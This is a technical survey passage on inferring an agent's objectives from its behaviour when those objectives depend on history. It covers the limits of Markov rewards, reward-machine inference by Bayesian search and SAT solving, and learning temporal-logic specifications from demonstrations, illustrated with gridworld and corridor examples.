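The fitted reward explains every observed action but ranks an equally acceptable policy last. This mistake matters if something stops the agent from following its usual policy. If an engineer disables action 1 in s₀, an agent that could replan for the XOR objective would switch to action 1 in s₁, but the fitted reward predicts that it will keep taking action 2 there.

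This reward is also just the policy written in another form. It has an entry for every state and gives no guidance about states the investigator has never seen. And it requires rewards that can depend on actions. With the state-only rewards that Ramachandran and Amir used, all four policies in this example have the same value because they visit the same states equally often.

### Moving to a new environment

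A task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. Abel and colleagues show this with two environments, X and Y, that have the same states and actions. The agent begins in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and the acceptable policies take action 1 in s₁ and action 2 in s₂. In X, action 1 keeps the agent in place and action 2 moves it to the other state, so an agent following an acceptable policy ends up in s₁ and stays there. In Y the effects are swapped, so it ends up in s₂. Rewarding the agent for being in s₁ captures the task in X and rewarding it for being in s₂ captures the task in Y, but no reward that depends only on the state captures it in both.

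The proof by Abel and colleagues covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. Rewarding the agent for action 1 in s₁ and action 2 in s₂ works in both environments. They suspect that similar examples exist for rewards that depend on actions, but they do not give one.

Objectives about what is possible are hard to express even with rewards on actions. Skalse and Abate call these modal objectives. Their main example is "you should always be able to return to the start". The agent does not have to go back, but it must not enter a state from which it could not. Whether a state is acceptable therefore depends on the transition function. Skalse and Abate show that for each environment, some Markov reward ranks all policies as the modal objective does. No single reward does so in every environment, unless the objective's dependence on the transition function never affects how it ranks policies.

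A mouse with this objective, placed in a maze with a one-way door, never goes through the door. A reward that penalises the squares beyond the door explains this behaviour perfectly. If an experimenter moves the door, the same reward penalises squares that are now safe and ignores squares that are now traps. An investigator who had seen only the first maze would have no warning of this. Running the agent in several environments would expose the error, and it also reduces ambiguity.

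### Policies that depend on the past

The construction that rewards named actions requires the agent to act the same way whenever it is in the same state, which an agent with memory may not do. Bowling and colleagues describe one such agent, which first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between an action with reward 0 and one with reward 1. Its objective is its average total reward minus a penalty for variance.

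If the first reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and there is no discounting, always choosing 1 for the second reward gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. This policy is better when the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, but the agent needs memory to follow it if the state does not record the first reward.

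Every Markov reward in a finite, discounted environment has an optimal policy that needs no memory. So if every optimal policy for an objective depends on the past, no Markov reward has the same optimal policies. Suppose an agent with such an objective chooses between two actions by an exact rule that depends on the past, and an investigator sees it take each action half the time in what looks like the same state. Under the Boltzmann model, the Markov reward that best explains this behavior makes the two actions equally valuable to the agent. It therefore gives each choice a probability of only 50%, even though the rule determines every choice.

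### Enlarging the state

The usual reply is to add the missing information to the state. If the variance-averse agent's state includes its first reward, its policy becomes a fixed choice in each state, and a Markov reward can explain it. "Always move in the same direction" becomes expressible if the state includes the direction of the first move, though a grid of 100 positions then has about 400 states. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolves the XOR example with a simple procedure for constructing new states, according to Bowling and colleagues.

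This reply works well for a designer, who knows the goal and can see what the state needs to record. An investigator is still trying to discover the goal, and so has to guess what to record. Putting the entire history into the state would avoid the guess, but an agent with four actions has about a million possible action sequences after ten steps, and a reward that treats each history separately gives no information about histories the investigator has not observed.

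Adding only a few facts to the state requires guessing which ones matter. If the agent might be tracking 20 events, recording whether each has happened multiplies the number of states by about a million, and this still leaves out the order of the events and how often each occurred. If the agent consistently acts differently depending on which of two routes it took to the same recorded state, the investigator learns that something is missing from the record, but not what.

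The missing information can also be about what is possible from the current state. For the modal mouse, the state could include whether the start is reachable from the current square. A reward that penalizes squares from which the start is unreachable would then work in any maze. Skalse and Abate propose a more general kind of reward, which can depend on how well the agent could do at other tasks from its current state. They sketch a learning algorithm for such rewards but have not tested it. An investigator trying to infer such a reward would first have to think of the task it depends on.

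Some objectives cannot be expressed as a reward even if the state records the whole history. The max-min agent prefers a coin toss between always eating and always drinking to either one, and no reward can produce that preference, because the expected return of the coin toss is the average of the other two returns. A history-dependent reward can still explain a deterministic agent that eats when it has had more water than food and drinks otherwise, but it cannot reproduce how the agent's objective ranks all policies.

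### Alternatives to Markov rewards

An investigator could also replace Markov rewards with a different formalism. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 formalisms by the policy orderings each can express. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself, it determines whether the first can express every ordering that the second can.

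Reward machines, which give a reward function a limited memory, can express everything that Markov rewards can and more. Linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, and Markov rewards can each express some orderings of policies that the other cannot. A formula in this logic is either true or false of a trajectory, so in a deterministic environment it can sort deterministic policies into only two groups and cannot rank three of them from best to worst.

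The most expressive formalisms allow almost any ordering, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that these are intractable to optimise in general. They conclude that no formalism is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current methods. Changing the formalism therefore often excludes different objectives, so an investigator needs some idea of what kind of objective the agent might have before choosing a formalism.

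This comparison covers only policies without memory, and allowing memory changes some of the results. Without memory, reward machines rank well below a formalism that orders policies by how often they make each transition. But a reward machine can distinguish between two policies with memory that make every transition equally often in a different order, which the frequency-based formalism can't do.

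## Reward machines: inferring objectives that depend on history

A reward machine stores only the part of an agent's history that affects later rewards. It can therefore express goals that a reward based only on position misses, without treating every history separately. Researchers at the University of Toronto introduced the idea in a 2018 conference paper, according to the university's *Reward Machines* page. Much of the later work helps designers specify tasks or helps agents learn them, whereas an investigator has to infer the machine from the agent's behaviour.

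### A corridor with a key and a door

An agent starts in the middle cell of a three-cell corridor. It fetches a key from the left cell, walks back, and opens a door in the right cell, which ends the episode. From either end cell the only move is back to the middle, so the agent chooses where to go only in the middle cell, twice per episode.

To describe this goal, we need a labelling function L, which assigns a label to each state. L labels the left cell "key", the middle cell "empty" and the right cell "door". The machine itself has a finite set of nodes, one of which is the starting node, and two nodes are enough for the corridor. When the machine is at node u and reads label l, a transition function δᵤ(u, l) gives the next node and an output function δᵣ(u, l) gives the reward for that step.

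| Current node | Label read | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | empty | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | key | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | door | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | empty | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | key | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | door | episode ends | 1 |

State u₁ means the agent has the key. The machine doesn't store anything else, such as how long the agent took or how often it passed through the middle.

Combining the machine with the environment gives a larger environment called the product. Each of its states is a pair (s, u) of an environment state s and a node u. If the agent takes action a in (s, u), it moves to (s′, u′) with probability T(s′ | s, a) when δᵤ(u, L(s′)) = u′, and with probability zero otherwise. The reward for the step, δᵣ(u, L(s′)), depends only on the current pair and the next state, so it is Markov again and Bellman's equation applies.

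With γ = 0.9, a step left from (middle, u₀) is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, because the route to the door by way of the key takes three steps. A step right is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.590. From (middle, u₁), a step right is worth 0.9 and a step left 0.729. The best move in the middle cell therefore depends on the node.

An investigator who records only positions can't see this. Over 10 episodes, the agent goes left from the middle cell 10 times and right 10 times. The position-only reward that fits best makes the two moves equally valuable, so the agent appears indifferent between them. An agent with this reward would go left first and right second in only a quarter of episodes.

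The position-only reward gives the 20 choices a probability of 1 in 2²⁰. Under the two-node machine, an agent that almost never errs makes all 20 with a probability close to 1, so the choices are about a million (2²⁰) times more probable under the machine. (With β = 10, the model predicts frequent errors, and the factor is about 21,000.) This comparison leaves out any prior penalty for the more complicated hypothesis, but an investigator who began with odds of a thousand to one against the machine would end with odds of about a thousand to one in its favour.

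Standard IRL methods fail in much the same way on larger tasks. Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022), in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested two memoryless methods in a gridworld laid out as an office. Both learned a reward that sent an agent to a single location, but failed on all four tasks with stages: bringing coffee, mail or both to the office, and patrolling four locations in order. Their own method succeeded on all four. It first searches for an automaton that makes the next label in each trajectory as predictable as possible, then runs maximum-entropy IRL on the product of the automaton and the environment. An automaton chosen this way may track things that help predict labels but have nothing to do with the agent's goal.

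### What a reward machine can't remember

Reward machines are still a restricted hypothesis space. Their memory can handle loops, conditions and interleaved tasks (Hyde and Santos, 2024, *Detecting Hidden Triggers*), but only for patterns that a finite automaton can recognise. For example, an agent's goal might be to deliver exactly as many parcels as it has collected. Representing that goal requires a count with no upper limit, but any particular reward machine can count only up to some fixed number.

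The labels are a tighter restriction in practice. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) states that labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and whether the episode has ended. Suppose the corridor had several empty cells between the key and the door, and the key's cell was also labeled "empty". Pacing back and forth could then produce the same labels as fetching the key, so no machine could distinguish them, however many nodes it had.

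### Bayesian inference over machines

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) keeps the Bayesian method of Ramachandran and Amir but searches over reward machines. Its hypothesis space contains the machines with a fixed number of nodes, set of labels and list of possible reward values. Two tables describe each machine, one giving the next node for each pair of node and label, and the other giving the reward.

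Each observation must also include history, so it consists of a state, the sequence of labels the agent has met so far, and the action it took. To score a candidate machine, the program runs the label sequence through the machine to find the node it ends at. Pairing that node with the observed state gives a state in the product, so the observation becomes an ordinary state and action. The program then solves the product for Q and multiplies the Boltzmann probabilities of the observed actions, as in the memoryless method.

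At the agent's second choice in the corridor, the state is the middle cell, the label sequence is "empty, key, empty" and the action is right. The machine in the table assigns this observation to u₁. A machine that never leaves u₀ would group it with the first choices, where the agent went left, and could do no better than 50%.

Ramachandran and Amir average many rewards sampled from the posterior, but it is unclear what the average of several machines would be. Topper and colleagues instead use simulated annealing to look for the single most probable machine. The search starts with a random machine and repeatedly proposes a random change. It always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse machine, which helps it move on from a machine that no single change would improve. A temperature parameter, T, makes the search less likely to accept worse machines as it goes on.

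An early version of the search changed one table entry at a time and got stuck, because escaping a poor machine often requires several changes at once. In the final version, every entry can change in the same step. Each entry's chance of changing starts at one half and falls until a typical proposal changes one or two entries.

The search moves from machine R₁ to machine R₂ with probability

min(1, [P(D | R₂) / P(D | R₁)]^(1/T) × P(R₂) / P(R₁)),

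where D is the data. Ordinary annealing would apply the power 1/T to the prior ratio too. Topper and colleagues leave the prior at full strength because they set the Boltzmann parameter (β here) to 50. With thousands of observations, the likelihood ratios are then so extreme that the prior would otherwise hardly matter.

The prior favours machines in which few entries give a reward or move the machine to a different node. Each entry has a prior probability of 3/4 of giving no reward and 3/5 of leaving the machine at the same node. In a three-node machine, each transition to a different node therefore makes the machine a third as likely.

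However, the method discounts the evidence heavily. In one of Topper and colleagues' gridworlds, the temperature T never falls below 200. At that temperature, the million-to-one advantage in the corridor shrinks to 2^0.1, or about 1.07, which is too little to justify adding a single transition. The method therefore needs long demonstrations, which they supplied.

| Gridworld | Nodes | Demonstrations | Expert's average return | Learner's average return |
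|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 3 | 1,000 episodes of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 100 episodes of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Two kinds of coffee | 4 | 300 episodes of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 |

In the first gridworld, the expert must reach a recharging station while avoiding lava and water, and if it gets wet, it must dry off on a towel before recharging. In the second, it must take coffee to an office without walking into the decorations. The third has two coffee machines, and the reward is 2 for delivering strong coffee and 1 for weak coffee. For each gridworld, the researchers ran the search three times, kept the reward machine with the best score, and computed an optimal policy for it. The learner's return is this policy's average return over 100 episodes. It can exceed the expert's return because the expert made random errors.

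These results show that the inferred machines were good enough to act on in the gridworlds they came from. The results are weaker evidence that the machines were correct, since an error in a part of the machine that a good policy never uses would not lower the return. Topper and colleagues also compare their method's running time favourably with that of an earlier method, which infers goals that an agent either achieves or does not. The earlier method has to compare every pair of hypotheses in advance, which was feasible for 930 hypotheses but not for the millions of machines considered here.

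### Ruling machines out with pairs of histories

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) use an agent's behaviour to rule out reward machines. They describe the agent by a prefix tree policy, π(a | s, σ), the probability that it takes action a in state s after the label sequence σ. The agent chooses its actions based on the state and the machine's current node. The investigator cannot see the node, but the label sequence determines it.

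If two label sequences lead to the same node, the agent must behave the same way after both whenever it is in the same state. Shehab and colleagues call a pair of sequences a negative example if the agent's action probabilities after them differ in at least one state, which means they must lead to different nodes. In the corridor, "empty" and "empty, key, empty" both end in the middle cell, but the agent goes left after the first and right after the second. This pair rules out every machine with only one node.

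They then use a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Each variable represents a possible transition, such as "label k takes node i to node j". Every node must have exactly one transition for each label, and the two sequences in every negative example must end at different nodes. They try machines with one node, then two, and so on until the solver finds a solution, so the result is the smallest machine that fits. A separate IRL step finds rewards that make the observed policy optimal in the product.

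The investigator can also require that repeating a label has no further effect. This condition, called non-stuttering, suits tasks in which it doesn't matter how long each stage takes. In the corridor, a two-node machine that meets this condition must move from the first node to the second on "key" and stay where it is on "empty".

Without the condition, "empty" could switch the machine back and forth, so that it distinguishes odd from even visits to the middle cell. A small reward for reaching the left cell after an odd visit and a larger one for reaching the right cell after an even visit would then produce the same 10 episodes. An experimenter could tell the two objectives apart by pushing the agent to the right on its first step. The agent would return to the middle without the key, then go left if it were pursuing the key or right if it had the odd-and-even objective.

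Shehab and colleagues don't need such interventions in their theory because they assume that the agent follows a maximum-entropy policy, which gives every action some probability, so every possible history eventually occurs. Even then, the investigator can identify the machine only up to policy equivalence. Two machines are policy-equivalent if they lead to the same prefix tree policy in that environment.

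### How long the histories have to be

An investigator can examine only histories of limited length, and the agent might change its behaviour later. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of |S| × u_max² labels are long enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is an upper bound on the number of nodes.

In the proof, the true machine and the inferred machine run side by side. Each step combines an environment state, a node of the true machine and a node of the inferred one, so at most |S| × u_max² combinations are possible. A longer history must repeat a combination, so we can cut out the loop between the two occurrences without changing where either machine ends. If the inferred machine wrongly merged two long histories, cutting out their loops would give two short histories that it also wrongly merged, and the solver would already have ruled that machine out.

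In the patrol task, an agent visits four rooms in order on a grid of 16 cells, and the machine has four nodes. The bound on history length is 16 × 4² = 256, but histories of six labels were enough. The solver found six solutions, all of them the true machine with its nodes renamed. The non-stuttering condition cut the negative examples from about 168,000 to about 7,300 without changing the result. With a hallway between the rooms, the agent needed longer to reach every node, and the experiment used histories of nine labels.

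The bound guarantees success, but an investigator can't use it to decide when to stop early. If all the remaining solutions differ only in how their nodes are named, shorter histories are enough, at least for machines within the assumed number of nodes.

### Two endings that look alike

One of their examples shows what this method can miss even when the true machine is in the space. A robot moves three coloured blocks among three piles and should build arrangement a, then arrangement b, without passing through a bad arrangement, d. If it succeeds, it gets a reward of 1 at every later step. If it passes through d, it gets a single reward of 0.2 and nothing afterwards.

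The true machine has four nodes, including one for the good ending and one for the bad. But once the robot reaches either ending, its actions no longer affect its reward, so it moves blocks at random and behaves the same way at both nodes. With histories of eight labels and a limit of four nodes, the solver found more than 1,000 machines that fit. The smallest had three nodes and merged the good ending with the bad one.

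The smaller machine can still account for the robot's avoidance of d, because rewards can depend on how the robot enters the merged node. But it can no longer represent one ending as rewarding forever and the other as worthless. Suppose an experimenter added a button that ended the episode. By pressing it, the robot would lose a stream of rewards in the good ending but nothing in the bad one. The three-node machine gives the same prediction for both endings.

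This is a problem of ambiguity, since the true objective was among the 1,000 candidates but was discarded by choosing the smallest machine. Simplicity is a reasonable way to choose among machines that fit equally well, but here the smallest machine did not distinguish success from failure.

### What both methods take for granted

Both methods need to know the labels and the environment's transition function. Topper and colleagues also fix the number of nodes and the possible reward values in advance, while Shehab and colleagues need only an upper bound on the number of nodes. Both assume the agent is close to optimal, which Topper and colleagues represent with the Boltzmann model and Shehab and colleagues with the maximum-entropy policy.

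Suppose the investigator of the corridor leaves the key out of the labels, so that the left and middle cells are both labelled "empty". The two choices in the middle cell now follow the sequences "empty" and "empty, empty, empty". Under the non-stuttering condition, these sequences always lead to the same node, so the SAT solver finds no solution at any size and the investigator learns that something is missing. Without the condition, the solver accepts a three-node machine that counts steps, and the inferred goal wrongly depends on the number of steps instead of the key.

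The Bayesian method would give no such warning. No two-node machine can separate the two sequences, so each candidate assigns the agent's choices in the middle cell an average probability of at most 50%, but the search would still return the highest-scoring machine.

The solver's clean failure also depends on knowing the agent's action probabilities exactly. Two samples of 100 choices rarely match exactly, even when they come from the same policy, so a program that treated every mismatch as a negative example would add nodes to fit noise. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) extends its results to recorded demonstrations from an optimal policy, and applies the method to a robotic arm moving in continuous space and to data from experiments with mice.

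Other methods get more information by observing the reward at each step or questioning a teacher. Memarian and colleagues (2020) ask a teacher which sequences of subgoals achieve the task. In *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) ask which of two sequences the teacher prefers and whether a proposed machine is correct.

### Learning the labels too

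Some recent methods try to learn the labels along with the machine, but several need the reward signal. Hyde and Santos look for steps with the same state, action and next state but different rewards. Such a conflict shows that the reward depends on something in the past. Their program finds the smallest machine whose nodes resolve every conflict, and so identifies the transitions that act as hidden triggers.

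Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, train a neural network to turn positions or images into symbols while also learning the machine's transitions and rewards. The whole system is trained to predict the observed rewards. In their experiments, they set the number of symbols to the correct value, five, but acknowledge that knowing this value in advance is unrealistic. The number of nodes mattered less, since results were similar with 5 and 30.

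Needing the reward signal seriously limits a method for finding out what a trained agent wants, because the recorded rewards reflect the task its developers intended. A reward machine fitted to the training rewards of the mouse that ran to the corner would show cheese as the mouse's goal.

At least two methods do not need the rewards. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) identifies the key events and the reward machine together from visual demonstrations, without predefined labels or prior knowledge of the reward. A robot trained with the resulting machine learned an optimal policy.

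Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, extend the SAT method to cases where the labels are unknown. The solver chooses both the machine's transitions and a label for each state. Negative examples are pairs of state sequences after which the agent acts differently in the same state. Shehab et al. prove that histories of |S| × u_max² states are long enough, the same bound as when the labels are known.

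In one test, a robot on a 16-cell grid repeatedly carried items from a pickup cell to a drop-off cell while avoiding four dangerous cells. From histories of nine states, the solver assigned one label to the pickup cell, one to the drop-off cell, one to the dangerous cells and one to all the remaining cells. It found 12 solutions, all of which matched the true reward machine and labelling except for the names of the labels and nodes. The same was true of the 36 solutions it found in the patrol task.

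The patrol task needed histories of nine states, compared with six when the labels were known. The nine-state histories produced about 414 million negative examples, which took up nearly 25 gigabytes. To reduce this, Shehab and colleagues developed a way to choose which histories to examine. They sample the machines that still fit and look for pairs of histories that about half of the sampled machines send to the same node and half to different nodes. If the agent behaves differently after the two histories, that comparison eliminates about half of the candidates.

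This method needed only about 292,000 negative examples for the patrol task and cut the total running time from about two hours to one. Of 30 trials, 29 reached the correct set of solutions by the time histories were 13 states long. A search that picked pairs at random still had 378 candidates left on average.

The method still requires a finite set of states, a bound on the number of nodes and, in the theory, exact knowledge of how the agent acts after each history. It also learns labels for states as the investigator has described them. In the corridor, it would learn a label marking the left cell as special without representing the key. If somebody then moved the key to another cell, the label would remain on the left cell unless the state description included the key's position.

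The agent's memory may also be unrelated to its objective. Shehab and colleagues distinguish between memory that tracks progress through a task and memory that makes up for what the agent can't currently observe. Suppose the left cell of the corridor contains, instead of a key, a sign showing whether there is food behind the door. An agent that wants only food might go left, read the sign, then go right. It would move exactly as the key-fetching agent does, and a two-node machine would explain its movements just as well. But its goal is to reach the food, and the second node would represent what it has learned about the world.

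## Temporal logic: inferring rules and task sequences from demonstrations

A person has to trace a reward machine's transitions node by node to see what goal it represents. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express many of the same goals in one readable line. Each formula is either true or false of a whole history. The hypothesis space can therefore be a set of formulas, and the investigator tries to find the one the agent is making true. Researchers usually call the formula a "specification" and the recorded behaviour "demonstrations".

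### Reading and running a formula

A trace lists the labels that hold at each step of an episode. Formulas combine labels with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). They also use four operators that refer to time.

| Formula | Name | True at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | there is a next step and p holds there |
| F p | eventually | p holds at this step or a later one |
| G p | always | p holds at this step and every later one |
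| p U q | until | q holds at this step or a later one, and p holds at every step before that |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step. In the corridor, the goal of fetching the key and then opening the door is F(key ∧ F door). A longer goal for a robot might be: reach a charger, never touch lava, and after getting wet, dry off on a carpet before charging. As a formula, this is

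F charger ∧ G ¬lava ∧ G(water → (¬charger U carpet)).

Some formulas change their meaning on finite traces. If an agent runs forever, G F a means that it keeps returning to a, while F G a means that it eventually goes to a and stays. If the episode ends, both are true exactly when a holds at the last step. An investigator who tests these two formulas on finished episodes can't use them to tell an agent that keeps returning to a from one that stays there.

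We can turn a formula into an automaton by rewriting it after every step as whatever the rest of the trace must satisfy. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use this technique, called formula progression, to compare candidate formulas. In the corridor, it gives:

| Formula still to satisfy | After "empty" | After "key" | After "door" |
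|---|---|---|---|
| F(key ∧ F door) | unchanged | F door | unchanged |
| F door | unchanged | unchanged | true |

Each row is a node of the automaton, and "true" is a final node that means success. If we add a reward of 1 for reaching it, we get the corridor's reward machine again. But the automaton's size can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length, as Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*.

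### What formulas add and what they leave out

If the reward is a weighted sum of state features, the reward for each cell is the same whether the agent visits the key or the door first. Such a reward can't favour charging when the robot is dry and penalise it when the robot is wet unless the state records whether the robot is wet. It can penalise lava, but a large enough reward elsewhere would still make a step into lava worthwhile. Under the formula G ¬lava ("never be in lava"), nothing can compensate for that step, because it makes the formula false whatever else happens.

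That strictness is a drawback when the agent makes trade-offs. An agent that values strong coffee at 2 and weak coffee at 1 satisfies "eventually deliver coffee" by delivering either one, and the formula can't express how much farther the agent would walk for strong coffee.

Like reward machines, LTL formulas can't express a rule that needs unlimited counting, although trained agents can learn to follow one, at least for limited counts. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, rewarded an agent on a 10 × 10 grid for doing one errand n times and then a second errand n times, with a larger reward for a larger n. Four of the five training runs reached n = 9, and the other got stuck at n = 1. Since episodes lasted 400 steps, a large enough automaton could fit everything these agents did, but its rule would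 be wrong for longer episodes.

Some rules, such as "visit the middle cell an even number of times", have a small automaton but no LTL formula. An investigator who replaces reward machines with LTL therefore gains readability but can no longer express some goals that depend on history.

### Comparing a rule with chance

An agent's behaviour satisfies countless formulas, many of them by accident. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) address this by comparing the demonstrations with what random behaviour would produce. Given a model of the environment, the demonstrations and a concept class (the set of allowed specifications), they look for the specification in the class with the highest posterior probability. Their likelihood uses the principle of maximum entropy, which assumes no more structure in the demonstrator's behaviour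 than the specification requires.

Suppose that 19 of 20 demonstrations satisfy a rule, and that an agent acting at random would satisfy it 90% of the time. We compare random behaviour with the hypothesis that the demonstrator follows the rule 95% of the time and is otherwise as random as possible. Each demonstration that satisfies the rule is 0.95/0.90 times as probable under this hypothesis as under random behaviour, and the one that breaks it is 0.05/0.10 times as probable. Together, the 20 demonstrations favour the rule by

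(0.95/0.90)¹⁹ × (0.05/0.10) ≈ 1.4,

which is almost no evidence. If random behaviour satisfied the rule only 5% of the time, the same 20 demonstrations would favour it by

(0.95/0.05)¹⁹ × (0.05/0.95) = 19¹⁸,

or about 10²³.

The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the environment. We learn little from an agent that never touches lava if the only lava is in a far corner, but much more if lava covers most of the direct routes.

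A high score rules out chance, but not a better rule that is missing from the class. Suppose the class contains "eventually reach the door" but not "fetch the key, then reach the door". All 20 runs of a key-fetching agent satisfy the first rule. If random behaviour satisfies it 5% of the time, the evidence favours that rule over chance by a factor of 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, even though the rule omits fetching the key.

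The method picks the most probable specification in the class, so it returns one even if the true specification is missing. The demonstrator in this framework is trying to teach the task, whereas a trained agent's runs may never include the situations that would distinguish two rules, because the agent isn't trying to teach anyone.

A later version, *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019), is better suited to environments with chance events. "Causal" means that the demonstrator's choices can depend only on what has already happened. To compute the likelihood, the method stores the environment's possible histories as a binary decision diagram, a graph that keeps only one copy of any repeated part. In a few toy examples, these diagrams were often much smaller than the full set of histories. The paper leaves open how to choose which specifications to score.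 This is a serious gap for an investigator, because a specification that nobody proposes can't be selected, even if the class contains it.

The specification language also affects the result. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) distinguishes a concept, the set of histories that count as success, from its representation, such as a formula or an automaton. If shorter representations get higher prior probabilities, the same concept can be likely in one language and unlikely in another, even when both can express it.

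### Filling in a template

Another approach is to fix the shape of the formula in advance and infer its parts. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, put a prior over LTL formulas and sample from the posterior. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), which uses the same model, gives the template as

φ = φ_global ∧ φ_eventual ∧ φ_order.

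The three parts contain conditions that must always hold, events that must happen at some point, and constraints on their order.

The likelihood is higher for stricter formulas when the demonstrations satisfy them. A formula with N clauses has 2^N possible combinations of true and false clauses, and the model treats them all as equally likely by chance. If a demonstration satisfies both a five-clause formula and a three-clause one, the likelihood of the five-clause formula is 2⁵/2³, or 4, times that of the three-clause formula.

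This shortcut needs no model of the environment, but it assumes random behaviour would satisfy each clause half the time. If random behaviour would satisfy a clause 90% of the time, a demonstration that satisfies it should raise the odds that the clause belongs in the formula by a factor of only 1/0.9, or about 1.11, instead of 2. Clauses that are easy to satisfy by accident can therefore enter the inferred formula on weak evidence.

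Shah and colleagues report over 90% similarity between the inferred and true specifications in both a synthetic domain and a real table-setting task. The demonstrations came from a teacher, and the tasks fit the template.

The inferred formula can omit a goal that does not fit the template. Suppose a robot's goal is to deliver either coffee or tea, and nobody has defined a label for "either drink". If half of the demonstrations deliver coffee and half deliver tea, neither "eventually coffee" nor "eventually tea" holds in all of them. The template can't join the two with "or", so the formula that fits every demonstration leaves out drinks.

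### Where the negative examples come from

A third approach uses examples of both success and failure. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, build on a method that turns the search for a formula into a constraint-solving problem. They represent a formula as a tree with a fixed number of nodes, each holding a label or an operator. One set of true-or-false variables records which symbol is at each node, and another records whether the part of the formula starting at that node is true at each step of each trace. Constraints connect the two sets, so that a "not" node, for example, is true exactly when the node below it is false. The whole formula must be true of the positive traces and false of the negative ones. The smallest tree that meets these constraints gives the simplest formula.

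The solver can report when no formula within the size limit fits the traces. But a large enough formula can fit any finite set of traces in which no trace is both positive and negative, because it can list the positive traces one by one. If the true rule isn't expressible, raising the size limit will eventually make the solver return a wrong formula instead of a useful report that none fits.

Fahim and colleagues also allow for faulty records. They consider every trace that differs from a recorded one by at most k label changes, and ask that at least one trace in each such group fit the formula. They tested this on synthetic traces, which they generated from known formulas and then corrupted, so there was no human or trained demonstrator. In one example, an air conditioner should come on one step after a room is both hot and occupied:

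G((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC).

In three of four tests, their method returned G(AC → occupied), meaning that the air conditioner is on only when somebody is in the room. This reverses the direction of the rule and leaves out the temperature. LTL can express the true rule, but the method searched for the smallest formula that misclassified no more than a quarter of the groups. The researchers judged that it recovered parts of the true rule in five of six further tests with other formulas. It did not return a formula equivalent to the true one in any of the ten tests.

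A more basic problem for an investigator studying a trained agent is that the record contains only what the agent did, with no other behaviour labelled as a failure. Without negative examples, even a formula that is true of every possible trace fits the record perfectly.

One solution is to compare the agent with other agents. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) does this with policies trained by reinforcement learning to cross a slippery frozen lake with holes and two campsites. It compares 10 policies trained on one task with 10 trained on other tasks. Because the ice makes outcomes uncertain, the formulas set a threshold on a probability, such as "the agent avoids holes forever with probability above 0.76". The program tries formulas from small to large and calculates each one's probability under every policy. It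 stops when it finds a formula whose probability is more than 0.05 higher under every policy in the first group than under any policy in the second.

This finds a difference between the two groups, which may be only part of a goal. When the first group of policies had learned to reach campsite a without falling into a hole and the second had learned only to reach a, the result was the threshold on avoiding holes. It did not include the campsite because both groups were trying to reach it. When the second group also included policies trained only to avoid holes, the result was fuller, "no hole until a", with the same threshold.

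In another test, the task was to visit a and then b, and the second group contained less successful policies from earlier in training. With enough policies, the program found that the successful ones were very likely to reach a and very likely to reach b, but it did not recover the order. The correct formula was within its size limits, so the failure came from ambiguity. The program only had to find a formula that separated the groups, and a formula without the order did that.

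If no formula within its limits separates the groups, the program returns nothing. This happened when Roy and colleagues compared two versions of a protocol for exchanging secrets and the number of secrets per party reached six. An investigator then knows to widen the search. But if the program returns a wrong formula that happens to separate the groups, nothing in the result shows that it is wrong.

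*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) generates its own negative examples. It assumes that the demonstrator's reward is known, but that the rule the demonstrator obeys while collecting it is not. A genetic algorithm looks for a formula that all the demonstrations satisfy and that earlier policies often violate. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy to collect as much reward as possible while obeying this formula. The new policy's runs are added to the negative examples, and the process repeats. The search does not restrict formulas to a template, but it penalises larger ones.

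They used 20 or 100 expert demonstrations per task, all of which satisfied a known formula. To compare the learned formula with this true formula, they took runs that satisfied the learned one and checked how many violated the true one.

| Task | True rule | Runs that broke the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 1.3% |
| Navigation | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5% |
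| Wiping | Press on the surface between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 0% |
| Inserting a peg | Keep specified contacts while tilting and inserting the peg | 11.2% |

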